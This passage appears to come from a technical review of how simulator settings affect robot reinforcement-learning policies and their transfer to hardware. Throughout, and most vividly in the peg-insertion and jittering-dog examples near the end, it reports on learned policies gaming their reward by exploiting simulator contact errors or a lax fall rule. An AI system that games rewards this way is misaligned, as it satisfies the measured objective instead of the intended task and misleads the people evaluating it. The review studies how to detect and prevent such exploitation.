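Macklin and colleagues explain the advantage by the way gravity enters the calculation. In one timestep h, it moves a free body by an amount proportional to h², and the solver has to undo that movement. Halving the timestep leaves a quarter as much to undo. The two blocks show how this competes with extra passes. Under a position-based solver without a warm start, they come to rest slightly inside the floor, at a depth where each timestep's correction balances gravity. With one pass, the depth is R·g·h², where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Dividing the timestep by n divides this by n². Making n passes instead divides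 it by only about n if R is much larger than n. For a timestep of 1/60 s and 16 passes in all:

| Mass ratio R | Resting overlap with 16 iterations | With 16 substeps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00004 mm | 0.01 mm |
| 10 | 0.76 mm | 0.11 mm |
| 100 | 15.8 mm | 1.1 mm |

For very heavy loads, the advantage of substeps approaches a factor of n, which matches the hundredfold difference in the loaded chain. For blocks of equal mass, iterations do better because each pass halves the error, so sixteen passes divide it by 65,536, compared with 256 for sixteen substeps. The two options break even at a mass ratio of about 3. Substeps can still be much more accurate when the masses are equal, as they were in the unloaded chain, where the top link also had to carry the load of the other links.

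Another reason to prefer substeps is that they update contact directions more often. Müller, Macklin and colleagues (2020) point out in *Detailed Rigid Body Simulation with Extended Position Based Dynamics* that traditional solvers freeze the direction of each constraint for several iterations. If a foot rolls over its edge during the timestep, extra iterations give a more exact answer for a contact direction that is already out of date. Shorter timesteps also reduce integration error, which extra iterations don't affect.

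Small substeps also have drawbacks. An engine that removes an overlap within a single substep must separate the bodies at a speed equal to the overlap depth divided by the substep length. For a 5 mm overlap, that is 0.3 m/s over 1/60 s but 4.8 m/s over a sixteenth of that time. Macklin and colleagues therefore cap the separation speed. They also found that errors in velocity-dependent forces, such as damping, shrink only in proportion to the substep length, and that very small substeps run into the rounding limits of 32-bit numbers. Long timesteps artificially damp motion in this type of solver, and substeps remove much of that damping. A policy that relied on it for balance would lose that help, as it would on the real robot.

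### NVIDIA's advice for robots

NVIDIA's *Articulation and Robot Simulation Stability Guide* likewise recommends trying a smaller timestep first when a complex robot is unstable. It notes that closed loops often need more than the default 60 steps a second and that humanoids often run at 100 or more. If the smaller timestep makes the robot stable, the guide recommends then trying fewer solver iterations, since the robot often stays stable and the simulation runs faster. NVIDIA's general documentation suggests reconsidering the simulation's configuration if it needs more than 30 iterations.

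For stiff joint motors, the guide advises that the motor's natural frequency times the timestep should not go much above 1, and suggests lowering the product with either more TGS iterations or a shorter timestep. It also recommends avoiding large mass ratios, which cause the problem shown in the table of passes.

Another option is to solve contacts near the end of each solver pass, so that the remaining error falls on other constraints. NVIDIA says this can reduce lasting penetration with less computation than a shorter timestep. It can also increase contact and friction forces, and NVIDIA counts the stronger grip as a benefit. The benefit is less clear when the goal is to prevent exploitation, because a policy could come to depend on a grip that the real hand doesn't have.

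The guide is about keeping a simulation stable, and it reports no measurements of accuracy or of policies. A stable simulation can still be wrong. When Tsounis and colleagues simulated an animatronic figure with parts weighing from 12 g to 49 kg, XPBD needed 100 iterations at a timestep of 0.2 ms. With fewer iterations or longer timesteps, the motors behaved as if they were softer than their settings. Even if that simulation were stable, a policy trained in it would learn to control motors softer than the real ones.

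### Effects on trained policies

The closest evidence on policies comes from comparing whole engines. *Midas* (2022) compares a simulator designed to prevent bodies from intersecting with Bullet, an older engine, on a peg-insertion task. After about 20 rounds of training, the policy trained in Midas succeeded in over 90 per cent of attempts, and the one trained in Bullet in around 75 per cent. In test cases, the Bullet policy also pushed the peg into the surrounding material, unlike the Midas policy. These results are consistent with accurate contact removing an exploit, but the two engines differ in much more than their number of iterations, and a simulator that forbids overlap will produce motion without overlap from any policy.

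Tsounis and colleagues found less of an effect in walking. They retrained policies for BDX, a small two-legged robot, in their own more exact simulator and saw performance similar to the original controllers trained in PhysX, though they give no figures. The result is plausible because a walking robot without closed loops has few contacts, and most of them are with a floor that cannot move. An earlier comparison, *Can Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control Generalize Across Physics Engines?* (2020), likewise found that how well policies carry over between engines depends on the task, not the learning algorithm.

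Their physics measurements suggest a further reason. They let BDX fall under random torques and measured how far each solver's forces violated the exact laws of contact. In the median timestep, their solver's error was about 70 times smaller than XPBD's and 240 times smaller than that of the GPU version of MuJoCo. At the 90th percentile, it was only 1.4 and 2.1 times smaller. They note that fast impacts cause large errors in every solver because none checks for collisions between timesteps. Training would push an exploiting policy toward these impacts, where a better solver helps least.

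More contact detail can make learning harder. In *Contact Reduction with Bounded Stiffness for Robust Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robot Assembly* (2023), a robot learned to insert two pins at once. With six or more simulated contact points, training never reached full success, possibly because the simulation became unstable and corrupted the force readings. A policy trained with four points succeeded every time on the real robot. With two points, the simulated contact forces were too inaccurate for the policy to transfer. Simplifying the contact problem can therefore be an alternative to adding solver iterations.

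A fixed iteration count leaves an error that the policy can partly influence, because an arm's effective mass at the fingertip changes with its posture and the policy can vary how many surfaces a hand presses on at once. At a mass ratio of 10, going from 4 to 16 iterations cuts the missing force from 68 to 22 per cent. If the policy can find a posture in which the ratio is 100, 16 iterations leave 85 per cent of the force missing. Extra iterations should therefore matter most in grasping, assembly and closed-loop mechanisms, and least for a robot walking on flat ground.

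A direct test would be to train policies with 4, 16 and 64 iterations at the same timestep and score them all in one much finer simulation. In PhysX, the test would have to use PGS, because changing the iteration count under TGS also changes the substep. PhysX can report the error its solver leaves, and MuJoCo can recompute the forces from the resulting motion at every timestep and record any mismatch. If a policy earns unusually high reward in the timesteps with the largest solver error, it is probably exploiting that error.

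## Do stiffer or more pessimistic contact settings stop policies from using false contacts?

Many engines model a contact as a stiff spring, so bodies that press together overlap slightly even when the solver computes every force exactly. Stiffer settings reduce the overlap but need a shorter timestep. There is little evidence on whether they also stop policies from exploiting the overlap. The largest measured improvement comes from an experiment that kept the contact settings unchanged and discarded training attempts with deep overlap. Friction is harder to set cautiously than stiffness, because the cautious value depends on the task.

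### Stiffness, overlap and the timestep

A body on a spring contact sinks until the spring's force equals its weight:

resting depth = weight / stiffness

A 15 kg quadruped standing on four feet puts about 37 newtons on each. With a stiffness of 50,000 N/m, each foot rests 0.7 mm inside the floor, and with 5,000 N/m it rests 7 mm inside. The spring is usually paired with a damper, which resists motion in proportion to speed. The damper determines how much a landing foot bounces but doesn't change the resting depth. At critical damping, the foot settles as fast as it can without bouncing.

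The stability limit of semi-implicit Euler, natural frequency times timestep below 2, also limits how stiff an undamped contact can be. For a single body on a spring, the square of the natural frequency equals g, the acceleration due to gravity, divided by the resting depth. This gives

longest stable timestep = 2 × √(resting depth / g)

or 6.4 ms for a depth of 0.1 mm and 2.0 ms for 0.01 mm. Making the overlap 100 times shallower therefore takes a timestep ten times shorter. The limit is tighter for a light foot under a heavy robot, because the spring has to be stiff enough for the whole load while only the foot's small mass oscillates on it. If a 0.2 kg foot supports 4 kg and should sink no more than 0.1 mm, the longest stable timestep is 1.4 ms.

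Physics engines differ widely in how long a timestep they can use when simulating firm contact. Abuelsamen describes a comparison by Erez and colleagues, who closed a simulated hand around a capsule and found the longest timestep at which the grip still held in each of four engines. These timesteps ranged from milliseconds to tens of microseconds, a factor of 500. MuJoCo, which the researchers had written themselves, worked at the longest timesteps.

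### How soft MuJoCo's default contact is

MuJoCo users control contact softness with two parameters. The first, solref, contains a time constant, which sets how quickly the contact corrects an overlap, and a damping ratio. The defaults are 0.02 seconds and 1, which is critical damping. The other parameter, solimp, sets the impedance, a number between 0 and 1 that describes how strongly the contact can resist. By default it rises from 0.9 at the surface to 0.95 at a depth of 1 mm. For a constant impedance d, MuJoCo's *Modeling* guide gives

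resting depth = a × (1 − d) × (time constant)² × (damping ratio)²

where a is the acceleration the body would have if the contact were absent. For a body under gravity alone, a is 9.8 m/s² whatever its mass, and the depth at an impedance of 0.95 is 0.2 mm.

A motor can press much harder than gravity does. If a fingertip with an effective mass of 0.1 kg pushes on a fixed surface with 10 newtons, a is 100 m/s² and the fingertip sinks 2 mm, which is a lot for a hand holding a small object.

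According to *Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics* (2021), MuJoCo's default contact stiffness is 2,000 to 2,500 N/m per kilogram of mass, far softer than many real objects, including common robots. A foot sinks even deeper when it lands. If the contact is critically damped, a foot landing at speed v sinks by about v times the time constant, divided by 2.7. The table shows this depth for a landing at 2 m/s, along with the longest timestep MuJoCo allows, which is half the time constant.

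| Time constant | Longest timestep allowed | Deepest overlap on landing | Resting overlap (impedance 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ms (default) | 10 ms | 15 mm | 0.2 mm |
| 10 ms | 5 ms | 7 mm | 0.05 mm |
| 4 ms | 2 ms | 3 mm | 0.008 mm |
| 2 ms | 1 ms | 1.5 mm | 0.002 mm |

Shortening the timestep alone does not make this contact stiffer. With the default solref, the foot sinks about 15 mm whether the timestep is 5 ms or 1 ms, so firmer contact also requires a shorter time constant. Making the time constant too short for the timestep is an easy mistake to miss. By default, MuJoCo raises any time constant below two timesteps to that minimum, so the contact is softer than the configuration file specifies.

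Settings also change meaning between engines. Newton, an engine that can run MuJoCo's solver, converts an ordinary stiffness and damping into solref. According to Newton's *MuJoCo Integration* page, it uses MuJoCo's defaults if either value is zero or negative, so setting the damping to zero also discards the chosen stiffness. PhysX offers an optional spring contact whose time constant NVIDIA defines as a full period of oscillation. Setting it to 0.02 seconds makes the contact about 40 times as stiff as the same value would in MuJoCo.

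A policy can benefit from deep overlap even when the contact adds no energy. A critically damped soft floor absorbs the energy of a landing rather than returning it. It also lowers the peak force of a hard landing, which helps the policy if the reward penalizes large forces. Similarly, a soft socket lets a peg cut through a corner that would block a real peg.

### Contact distances and separation speed in PhysX

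PhysX normally treats contacts as rigid and tries to prevent overlap by generating contact points before shapes touch. The contact offset is the distance from a shape's surface at which this starts. It is 2 cm by default, according to NVIDIA's *Advanced Collision Detection*, so two shapes start to interact when they are 4 cm apart. At a timestep of 5 ms, a foot would have to move faster than 8 m/s to cross that distance between two checks. NVIDIA advises a larger offset for longer timesteps but warns that too large an offset creates unnecessary contact points, which slow the simulation and can cause odd behaviour.

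A related setting, the rest offset, determines how far apart two shapes come to rest. A positive value leaves an air gap and a negative value allows overlap. Positive values in effect make every part slightly thicker, so they are not a safe way to add pessimism. For example, if a peg has 0.25 mm of room on each side in its hole, rest offsets that add up to more than 0.25 mm make insertion impossible.

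The maximum depenetration velocity limits how much speed the solver may add to push overlapping bodies apart, as NVIDIA's *PxRigidBody* reference describes. If a 1 kg object overlaps another by 20 mm, removing the overlap within one 5 ms timestep takes a speed of 4 m/s. An object that keeps that speed gains 8 joules. A cap of 1 m/s reduces the gain to at most 0.5 joules, and a cap of 0.1 m/s makes it negligible.

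But the bodies then stay overlapped for longer, 20 ms at 1 m/s and 200 ms at 0.1 m/s. At 50 decisions a second, 200 ms is ten policy steps. Epic Games' *Physics Settings in the Unreal Engine Project Settings* describes the same trade-off for its game engine, where a cap improves stability but leaves objects overlapping. A low cap is therefore a good remedy for launches such as the one in Zhou and colleagues' basket recordings. It doesn't stop a policy from gaining reward while the peg is inside the socket wall, and it may give the policy more time to use the overlap.

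### Policies trained on softer and stiffer contact

*Learning Deployable Locomotion Control via Differentiable Simulation* (2024) gives the clearest sign that a policy can depend on soft contact. It trained a four-legged robot to walk under several contact models. Its differentiable simulator computes how the reward would change with each action, and the learning algorithm follows these gradients. The soft spring contact model gave the highest reward, but a robot using a policy trained with it lost its balance under hard contact and fell after a few timesteps.

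A policy that exploits false contacts would produce this pattern of high training reward and immediate failure in a stricter simulation, but a policy that had only adapted its timing to a soft floor might fall too. Training a policy with hard contact and then running it on the soft floor would help separate the two explanations. If that policy also fell, the mismatch between the floors would be enough to explain the failure.

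The researchers could not make the spring stiffer because the gradients grew rapidly and diverged. Most reinforcement learning for robots doesn't use simulator gradients, so it doesn't face this obstacle. They had more success with a smoothed version of hard contact. Policies trained with it learned about as well as those trained with hard contact, and they walked more smoothly, without the erratic footholds that hard contact produced. *DiffSim2Real* (2024) used a differentiable simulator to train policies for the real ANYmal D quadruped. It also tested whether the simulated dynamics were valid under hard contact, by training policies in its own simulator with a conventional algorithm and running them in Isaac Sim.

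Some overlap can be harmless. *Whole-Body Model-Predictive Control of Legged Robots with MuJoCo* (2025) used MuJoCo to plan motions for real legged robots, and found that moderate sinking into the simulated ground caused no problems on the hardware. Slipping in the simulator did cause problems. With default settings, the simulated feet slid when they should have gripped, which made the planned motions jerky and hard for the robot to execute. Raising impratio from 1 to 100 fixed this by making contacts resist sliding more strongly relative to penetration. Each planning iteration for the quadruped then took about 20 ms instead of 10.

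This result may not carry over to learned policies. The planner kept recomputing its motion from the robot's measured state, so it could correct for small contact errors. It also did not train over thousands of attempts, during which a learning algorithm might find an error to exploit.

Contact can also be too stiff. Each contact point acts as its own spring, so when two bodies touch at N points, the total stiffness in one direction can reach N times the intended value. Vuong and Pham demonstrated this in *Contact Reduction with Bounded Stiffness for Robust Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robot Assembly* by sliding a box down a slope divided into many small pieces. A real box reached the bottom, but the simulated one, with up to 512 contact points, got stuck because the excessive contact force produced too much friction. When they capped the total stiffness, the simulated box closely followed the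 path that Newton's laws predict.

The cap also let them train a two-pin insertion policy with ten contact points, which succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts on the real arm. It took 2.9 seconds, compared with 3.6 for their four-point policy, because it had learned to tilt the pins while searching for the holes. Tilting can create five or six contact points, which the four-point model can't represent.

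This is the closest published test of contact stiffness that includes transfer to a real robot, and its results favour limiting stiffness. However, Vuong and Pham did not try the uncapped policies with six or more points on the robot, so it is unknown how an over-stiff policy would have failed there.

### Discarding attempts with deep overlap

Tang and colleagues left the physics as it was and changed what the policy learned from. Their method, the simulation-aware policy update, measures the deepest overlap between peg and socket in each training attempt. If it exceeds 1 mm, the attempt does not count in the update. Otherwise the algorithm multiplies the attempt's return by

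1 − tanh(overlap / scale)

which is 1 when there is no overlap and falls towards 0 as the overlap deepens. With a scale of 1 mm, for example, an attempt would keep 90 per cent of its return at an overlap of 0.1 mm, 54 per cent at 0.5 mm and 24 per cent at 1 mm.

The researchers compared four versions: one that ignored overlap, one that only discarded attempts, one that only down-weighted them, and one that did both. They trained each with five random seeds and tested every policy in 1,000 simulated trials. The combined version had a success rate of 84.9 to 87.6 per cent. None of the others exceeded 40 per cent, whether every success counted or only those with less than 0.5 mm of overlap.

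The effect is large, but much of it may not come from reduced exploitation. A policy that had learned to push pegs through socket walls should have scored well when all successes counted and badly under the strict limit. The policy that ignored overlap scored badly in both cases. Overlapping attempts apparently kept it from learning the task at all, perhaps because it was rewarded for movements that failed as soon as contact was simulated properly. Tang and colleagues likewise concluded that the combined version was best at learning in general, as well as at avoiding overlap.

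The paper doesn't explain why neither measure worked alone. Discarding alone treats a 0.9 mm overlap the same as none, while down-weighting alone still lets the policy learn from very deep overlaps. Either could be the reason, but the experiment doesn't test this.

The paper also includes no run with stiffer contacts or a shorter timestep, so it can't show that filtering works better than changing the settings. The physics ran at 120 steps a second, the highest rate the researchers considered practical with their computers. By the square-root rule for a spring contact, cutting resting overlap a hundredfold would take 1,200 steps a second. Filtering avoids those extra steps, but it only catches the kind of error it measures, which here is the overlap between peg and socket.

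On the real robot, the full system inserted 46 of 60 pegs and succeeded in 100 of 120 attempts across pegs, gears and electrical connectors. Nearly all the failures came from parts slipping in the gripper or wedging in the socket. Tang and colleagues did no real-robot tests of policies trained without the overlap filter, so the filter's contribution to these results is unknown.

*FORGE* (Noseworthy, Tang and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up project, penalized force instead of overlap, subtracting reward whenever the contact force exceeded a set threshold. In a spring contact, force is proportional to overlap, so limiting one also limits the other. On a real arm, the policy inserted a peg in 84 per cent of 45 trials. Without the penalty, success was 64 or 71 per cent, depending on the stiffness of the arm's controller. In a nut-threading task without the penalty, the nut always slipped out of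 the gripper.

*HydroShear* (2026) reports similar behaviour from a robot with soft touch sensors. Peg-insertion policies trained without a contact penalty pressed so hard that they damaged the sensors' membranes, while policies trained with one made controlled contact. Both projects show that contact penalties produce gentler and more reliable robots. Their results are weaker evidence about simulator exploitation, because pressing too hard would damage parts even if the simulation were perfect.

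*HydroShear* also shows that overlap isn't always an error. It computes simulated touch readings from how far an object sinks into the sensor's soft surface, so it only works in an engine that allows overlap. Making this contact rigid would remove the signal that the policy relies on.

Research on multi-fingered hands rarely measures how far a fingertip sinks into the object it is gripping, and none of the surveyed papers reports it. Abuelsamen points out that the depth of a soft contact under load depends on the chosen stiffness. Of the 21 methods for turning an object in the hand, three include some measure of hand-object contact in the reward, and none includes overlap. Adding an overlap penalty should not be difficult, since NVIDIA's benchmark code for assembly already computes the depth and scales down the reward as the depth approaches a millimetre.

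### When low friction is cautious

Friction is the sideways force that keeps surfaces from sliding. In the standard model, it can be at most the friction coefficient times the force pressing the surfaces together. A foot on flat ground can therefore push at up to 22 degrees from vertical before it slips if the coefficient is 0.4, and up to 39 degrees if it is 0.8.

Low friction is a pessimistic setting for walking because every push that is possible at a friction coefficient of 0.4 is also possible at 0.8. A gait that never slips on the slippery floor can therefore produce the same forces on the grippier one. However, lower friction also limits acceleration more tightly, to 3.9 m/s² on flat ground at 0.4, compared with 7.8 m/s² at 0.8.

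Low friction is optimistic for a task that needs sliding. Pushing a 2 kg box across a table takes 3.9 newtons at a friction coefficient of 0.2 and 9.8 newtons at 0.5. A policy that learned to push with 5 newtons at 0.2 would not move the real box if its coefficient were 0.5.

Peg insertion combines both cases, because the gripper needs friction to hold the peg, but friction between the peg and the hole makes the peg wedge. A pessimistic simulation would therefore use low friction at the fingers and high friction in the hole. This would prepare a policy for the slipping and wedging that Tang and colleagues saw in their trials. They suggest simulating friction more accurately as one remedy.

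By default, a contact in MuJoCo uses the larger of the two surfaces' friction coefficients, so lowering the friction of a robot's feet to 0.4 has no effect if the floor stays at 1.0. Users can avoid this by giving one surface priority or by specifying the friction for a particular pair of surfaces.

Sometimes neither raising nor lowering friction in the simulator is a safe choice. Antonova and Cruciani studied pivoting, in which a robot holds a tool between two fingers and swings it to a new angle by moving its arm and adjusting its grip. If friction is too high, the tool doesn't turn, and if it is too low, the tool swings too far or falls.

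*Unlocking the Potential of Simulators* (2017) built a simple simulator for pivoting a held tool to a target angle, with two links, a basic friction model, 10 per cent noise on the friction values, and random delays in the arm and fingers. On a real Baxter robot, a policy trained in it reached the target angle in about 93 per cent of 30 trials with a tool whose friction had been estimated, and 83 per cent of 30 trials with a tool whose friction had not. In simulation, the policy still succeeded 40 per cent of the time when friction was changed by 250 to 500 per cent. Policies trained in V-REP, a general-purpose simulator with a reputation for high fidelity, failed completely on the robot, swinging the tool in random directions or dropping it.

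Antonova and Cruciani attribute this result to V-REP's oversimplified model of how the robot carries out commands, not to its contacts, so it doesn't show that detailed contact physics is unnecessary. Their own simulator differed in its control delays, friction model and noise, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one of them. The comparison does show that moderate variation around a measured friction value can work when there is no pessimistic value to choose.

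Random variation doesn't always help. Noseworthy and colleagues varied friction, mass and controller properties during training, and their peg policy succeeded in 84 per cent of trials with this variation and 91 per cent without it. With 45 trials each, the difference could be chance. Measuring the real system can matter more than adding variation. Abuelsamen found one result linking the accuracy of a simulated model to success on hardware. The robot grasped an object in 8 of 10 attempts with the best-fitted model and in none with the worst.

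Adding damping as a safety margin can also make a policy perform worse on the real robot. Engineers often add arbitrary friction and damping to keep a simulation stable. Tang and colleagues found that policies stopped short of their targets on the real arm, and that removing these terms from the simulation partly fixed this.

Changing stiffness or friction can't correct a contact that is in the wrong place. Simulators often replace a hollow object with a simpler solid shape that fills the hollow, so a simulated finger stops at a surface that doesn't exist. Stiffening this contact only makes the false surface firmer, so the remedy is a more accurate collision shape. *ConCent* (2026) also points out that fitting or randomising parameters has fundamental limits when the structure of the simulated contacts is wrong.

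## Does a slower control rate leave the policy less to exploit?

A policy that makes fewer decisions per second cannot command fast vibrations, and it usually misses contact errors lasting only a few milliseconds. A slower control rate should therefore remove exploits that depend on either. Real robots vibrate less at lower control rates, but no published study appears to measure how exploitation changes with the rate. Slower control also delays the robot's response to a push or an unexpected contact.

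### Changing the policy step without changing the physics

With a 5 ms physics timestep, a decimation of 4 gives a control rate of 50 Hz. Raising the decimation to 20 lowers the rate to 10 Hz without changing the accuracy of the physics. Simulators with the same control rate can also use very different physics timesteps. *Rapidly Learning Soft Robot Control via Implicit Time-Stepping* (2025) compares two simulators at 10 Hz, one taking 2 physics timesteps per decision and the other 500.

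The target stays fixed between decisions. To make a joint oscillate, the policy has to alternate the target, so one full oscillation takes at least two policy steps. At 50 Hz, the policy can command at most 25 oscillations a second.

How closely the joint follows depends on the PD controller's gains, Kp and Kd. They set the joint's natural frequency, √(Kp / inertia), and its damping ratio, which NVIDIA's *Gain Tuner Extension* gives as

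damping ratio = Kd / (2 × inertia × natural frequency)

A joint overshoots its target if its damping ratio is below 1 (underdamped) and approaches it slowly if the ratio is above 1 (overdamped). A joint with a Kp of 50 newton-metres per radian, a Kd of 2 and an inertia of 0.02 kg·m² has a natural frequency of 50 radians a second and a damping ratio of exactly 1. The table shows how this joint behaves at different control rates, and how often a decision would coincide with a contact error lasting 5 ms.

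| Control rate | Policy step | Fastest oscillation the policy can command | Share of a target change still to come at the next decision | Chance that a decision falls within the contact error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 Hz | 5 ms | 100 a second | 97% | 100% |
| 100 Hz | 10 ms | 50 a second | 91% | 50% |
| 50 Hz | 20 ms | 25 a second | 74% | 25% |
| 20 Hz | 50 ms | 10 a second | 29% | 10% |
| 10 Hz | 100 ms | 5 a second | 4% | 5% |

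A policy running at 200 Hz observes every such error as it happens and can learn to respond to it, whereas one running at 10 Hz misses 19 out of 20 and observes only their after-effects on the robot's position and velocity.

At a slower control rate, the PD controller still responds to every false contact, because it computes a new torque at every physics timestep. If a false contact changes the joint's velocity by 5 radians a second, the damping term changes the torque by 10 newton-metres, whatever the control rate. The controller's numerical stability depends on the natural frequency times the physics timestep, so the control rate doesn't affect that either. For the example joint, this product is 0.25 at a 5 ms timestep and 0.1 at 2 ms. DART's *Control Gain Tuning (Discrete-Time)*, a guide for another physics engine, suggests 0.1 for stiff, accurate tracking.

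A slower control rate also leaves exploits that don't depend on fast control. If the policy sets a target 0.5 radians beyond a surface, the controller presses with 25 newton-metres for as long as the target stays there, which may be enough to push a peg into a socket wall. In a simulation without noise, a slow policy can also land a foot at a favourable instant within the timestep without reacting to anything, because a slightly different target shifts the landing by a millisecond.

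### Jitter on a real arm

Bronars and colleagues ran the most systematic test of the control rate, on a Franka Research 3 arm with 49 combinations of Kp and Kd. For each combination, they recorded the real arm moving back and forth for four seconds, then adjusted the stiffness, damping, inertia and friction of the simulated joints until the two motions matched, a process called system identification. They trained reaching policies in the fitted simulation at 50 Hz and ran them on the arm without further training. Then they trained new policies at 10, 20 and 100 Hz.

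Across all gain settings, the share of runs with jitter failures fell from 21.8 per cent at 100 Hz to 5.0 per cent at 10 Hz. The steepest fall came between 50 and 20 Hz. Over the same range, the example joint in the table above goes from barely responding before the next decision to mostly settling, although the Franka's joints cover a wide range of gains.

The researchers give the same explanation. At a low control rate, the joints settle before the next decision, so the policy has less opportunity to react to a transient that was absent from simulation and amplify it into a vibration. Two observations support this. The arm's low-level controller was stable under smooth commands and shook only when a policy was in control. In matched runs, the trajectory error was also largest where the policy's outputs on the real arm differed most from its outputs in simulation.

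Stiff, overdamped controller gains gave the best system identification, with less than a tenth of the error of other settings, but the worst transfer. When the arm had to reach given joint angles, the mean difference between real and simulated trajectories was 0.043 for these gains and 0.010 for the rest. The differences were 0.060 and 0.018 for policies trained with parameters varied by up to 10 per cent. The researchers suggest that stiff, heavily damped joints hide effects such as flexibility and friction during identification, then amplify the resulting errors when a policy controls the arm.

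Nothing in the simulated scores gave this away. With suitable tuning, reinforcement learning found successful policies in simulation for stiff and soft gains alike.

The paper also contains a formula for how random action errors move a joint. If the errors are independent of each other and of the robot's motion, with noise strength σ²,

variance of the position error = σ² × Kp / (2 × Kd)

By this formula, more damping should help, and it did help policies that learned by imitating demonstrations. In simulated block stacking, these policies succeeded 85 per cent of the time with soft, overdamped gains and 39 per cent with other gains. In the transfer tests, however, errors were larger with more damping, probably because a policy's errors on a real arm depend on the motion. The errors depend on what the policy has just observed, which depends on its last action.

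The formula also shows that random errors move the joint more at a lower control rate. When the controller holds each error for a whole policy step, the noise strength grows with the length of the step. For the example joint, the variance of the position error is about an eighth of the variance of the action errors at 100 Hz and about 70 per cent of it at 10 Hz. Slow control therefore does not reduce jitter by averaging out random errors, and the reduction probably comes from breaking the feedback between policy and joint.

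This jitter is related to exploitation but differs from it, because the policies started shaking on the hardware and gained no reward by it. Both depend on how the simulated robot responds over a few milliseconds. Slower control weakens that dependence, so it could plausibly reduce both, but this experiment measured only jitter.

Two details make the effect of the control rate harder to isolate. The learning algorithm multiplied future rewards by 0.99 for each decision of delay, so a reward lost half its weight after 69 decisions, which is 0.7 seconds at 100 Hz and 6.9 seconds at 10 Hz. The slower policies may have learned to settle calmly because later rewards counted for more in their training. The simulation also used a 10 ms physics timestep to save computing time, while the real arm updated its torque every millisecond. At 100 Hz the decimation was therefore 1, so the simulated controller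 updated its torque only once per policy decision. A finer timestep might have reduced the jitter at 100 Hz without slower control.

### Walking at 8 decisions a second

Gangapurwala, Campanaro and Havoutis (2022) report experiments more relevant to exploitation in *Learning Low-Frequency Motion Control for Robust and Dynamic Robot Locomotion*. They trained locomotion policies for the quadruped ANYmal C at control rates from 5 to 200 Hz. The physics timestep was always 2.5 ms, so the decimation ranged from 80 at 5 Hz to 2 at 200 Hz. They did not randomise the dynamics for these policies, so each one was free to adapt to the peculiarities of a single simulator.

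On the real robot, the 200 Hz policy drove the joints so aggressively that they vibrated. The problem eased at lower rates and disappeared at 25 Hz and below. The researchers suspect that the fast policies had overfitted to the simulation and its imperfect motor model. This could mean that the policies exploited the simulator's errors, or only that they relied on the simulated motors responding at a certain speed. Running the 200 Hz policy in a much finer simulation with the same motor model would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper reports no such run.

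The comparison is otherwise careful. At every rate, a reward lost half its weight after three seconds, which avoids the discounting problem in the Franka experiment. The researchers also added up rewards at every physics timestep instead of every decision and kept the amount of data per update constant. They still had to slightly retune the reward terms for smooth actions and posture.

They then measured how strongly each policy's output depended on each of its inputs. A 200 Hz policy relied heavily on joint velocities and the recent history of the joints. A 10 Hz policy used joint velocities little and the body's velocity hardly at all. A false contact impulse shows up first as a jump in velocity, so a policy that barely uses velocity has less to react to.

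Slow policies also tolerated longer delays between command and movement. In simulation, the 200 Hz policy withstood a delay of up to 20 ms, the 50 Hz policy 50 ms, and the 10 Hz policy 90 ms. This matters because a gait that works only with perfect timing may depend on details that no real robot reproduces.

*LoComposition* (2026) compares two quadruped policies at a fixed control rate. The bouncier one mastered harder terrain in simulation but did worse on the real robot. It spent 22 to 26 per cent of the time with no foot on the ground, while the calmer one always kept at least one foot down. Adding a 20 ms delay in simulation raised the bouncier policy's velocity error from 0.17 to 0.47 and the calmer one's from 0.19 to 0.26. Galloping animals also have moments with no foot on the ground, so the bouncier gait was not necessarily an exploit, but its higher score depended on timing that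 the hardware could not match.

Changes to a policy's inputs and training can make it less sensitive too. Gangapurwala and colleagues also trained policies that took terrain data as input, and tested them on simulated stairs. The 10 Hz policy succeeded in 86 per cent of 100 runs and the 200 Hz policy in 52 per cent. After they added four recent joint states to the inputs and randomised the dynamics, the rates rose to 94 and 95 per cent. Most of the fast policy's improvement came from the joint history, which suggests that it had lacked information about how the motors were responding.

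A lower rate can also reduce the effects of a wrong model without correcting the model. Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026), in *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*, balanced a pole on a real cart at 50 and 100 Hz. One policy added a learned correction to a fixed controller designed from an approximate model. It oscillated slightly at 50 Hz and persistently at 100 Hz. Another policy, trained without the fixed controller, was stable at both rates. On a real quadrotor, the version with the fixed controller crashed at both rates, while the other completed the course.

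Some groups lower the control rate in practice. The soft-robot project mentioned above adapted tasks from earlier work and cut the control rate from 3,500 Hz to 10 Hz, or 2 Hz for tasks with contact, on the grounds that high rates often widen the reality gap through compounding errors. It also replaced torque commands with changes in the robot's shape, and it reports no test of the rate alone. *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Muscle-Actuated Robots via Generalized Actuator Networks* (2026) runs its physics at 500 Hz for numerical stability and its policy at 100 Hz, mainly because this improved learning.

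### Torque commands at low rates

How far the control rate can fall depends on whether the policy commands torques or target positions. With a torque command, no feedback corrects an error until the policy's next decision. If the torque on the example joint is wrong by 0.2 newton-metres, the joint drifts 0.0003 radians in one policy step at 120 Hz and 0.022 radians at 15 Hz, 64 times as far. With a target position, the PD controller pushes back as the joint drifts, so the same torque error can hold the joint no more than 0.004 radians from its target at any control rate.

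Peng and van de Panne (2016), in *Learning Locomotion Skills Using DeepRL*, tested the effect of control rate by training separate policies at 15, 30, 60 and 120 Hz for a simulated biped and a simulated dog that could move only in a vertical plane. The policies learned to imitate reference motions by commanding torques, target joint angles, target joint velocities or the activation of simulated muscles. As the rate fell, policies that commanded torques deteriorated faster than those that commanded target angles or velocities. Muscle-driven policies seemed to do better at low rates than at high ones, which the researchers could not explain.

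Even at 60 Hz, torque commands worked less well than target angles for the dog, the more complicated body. Its bounding scored 0.80 with torques and 0.98 with target angles, where 1 is a perfect imitation. A running biped scored almost the same with both. These scores come from the training simulator, so they show which policies learned the task but are weak evidence about exploitation.

With one of the torque policies, the simulated dog moved with an unnatural jitter and was surprisingly resistant to falling on bumpy ground. An attempt ended only if the dog's trunk touched the ground for an extended time, and Peng and van de Panne suspect that the jitter kept each contact too short to count as a fall. If so, the policy exploited the task's rules rather than the physics, but it needed fast movement to do so. A slower control rate might therefore have prevented the exploit, as might a stricter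 definition of a fall.

### Tasks that need fast feedback

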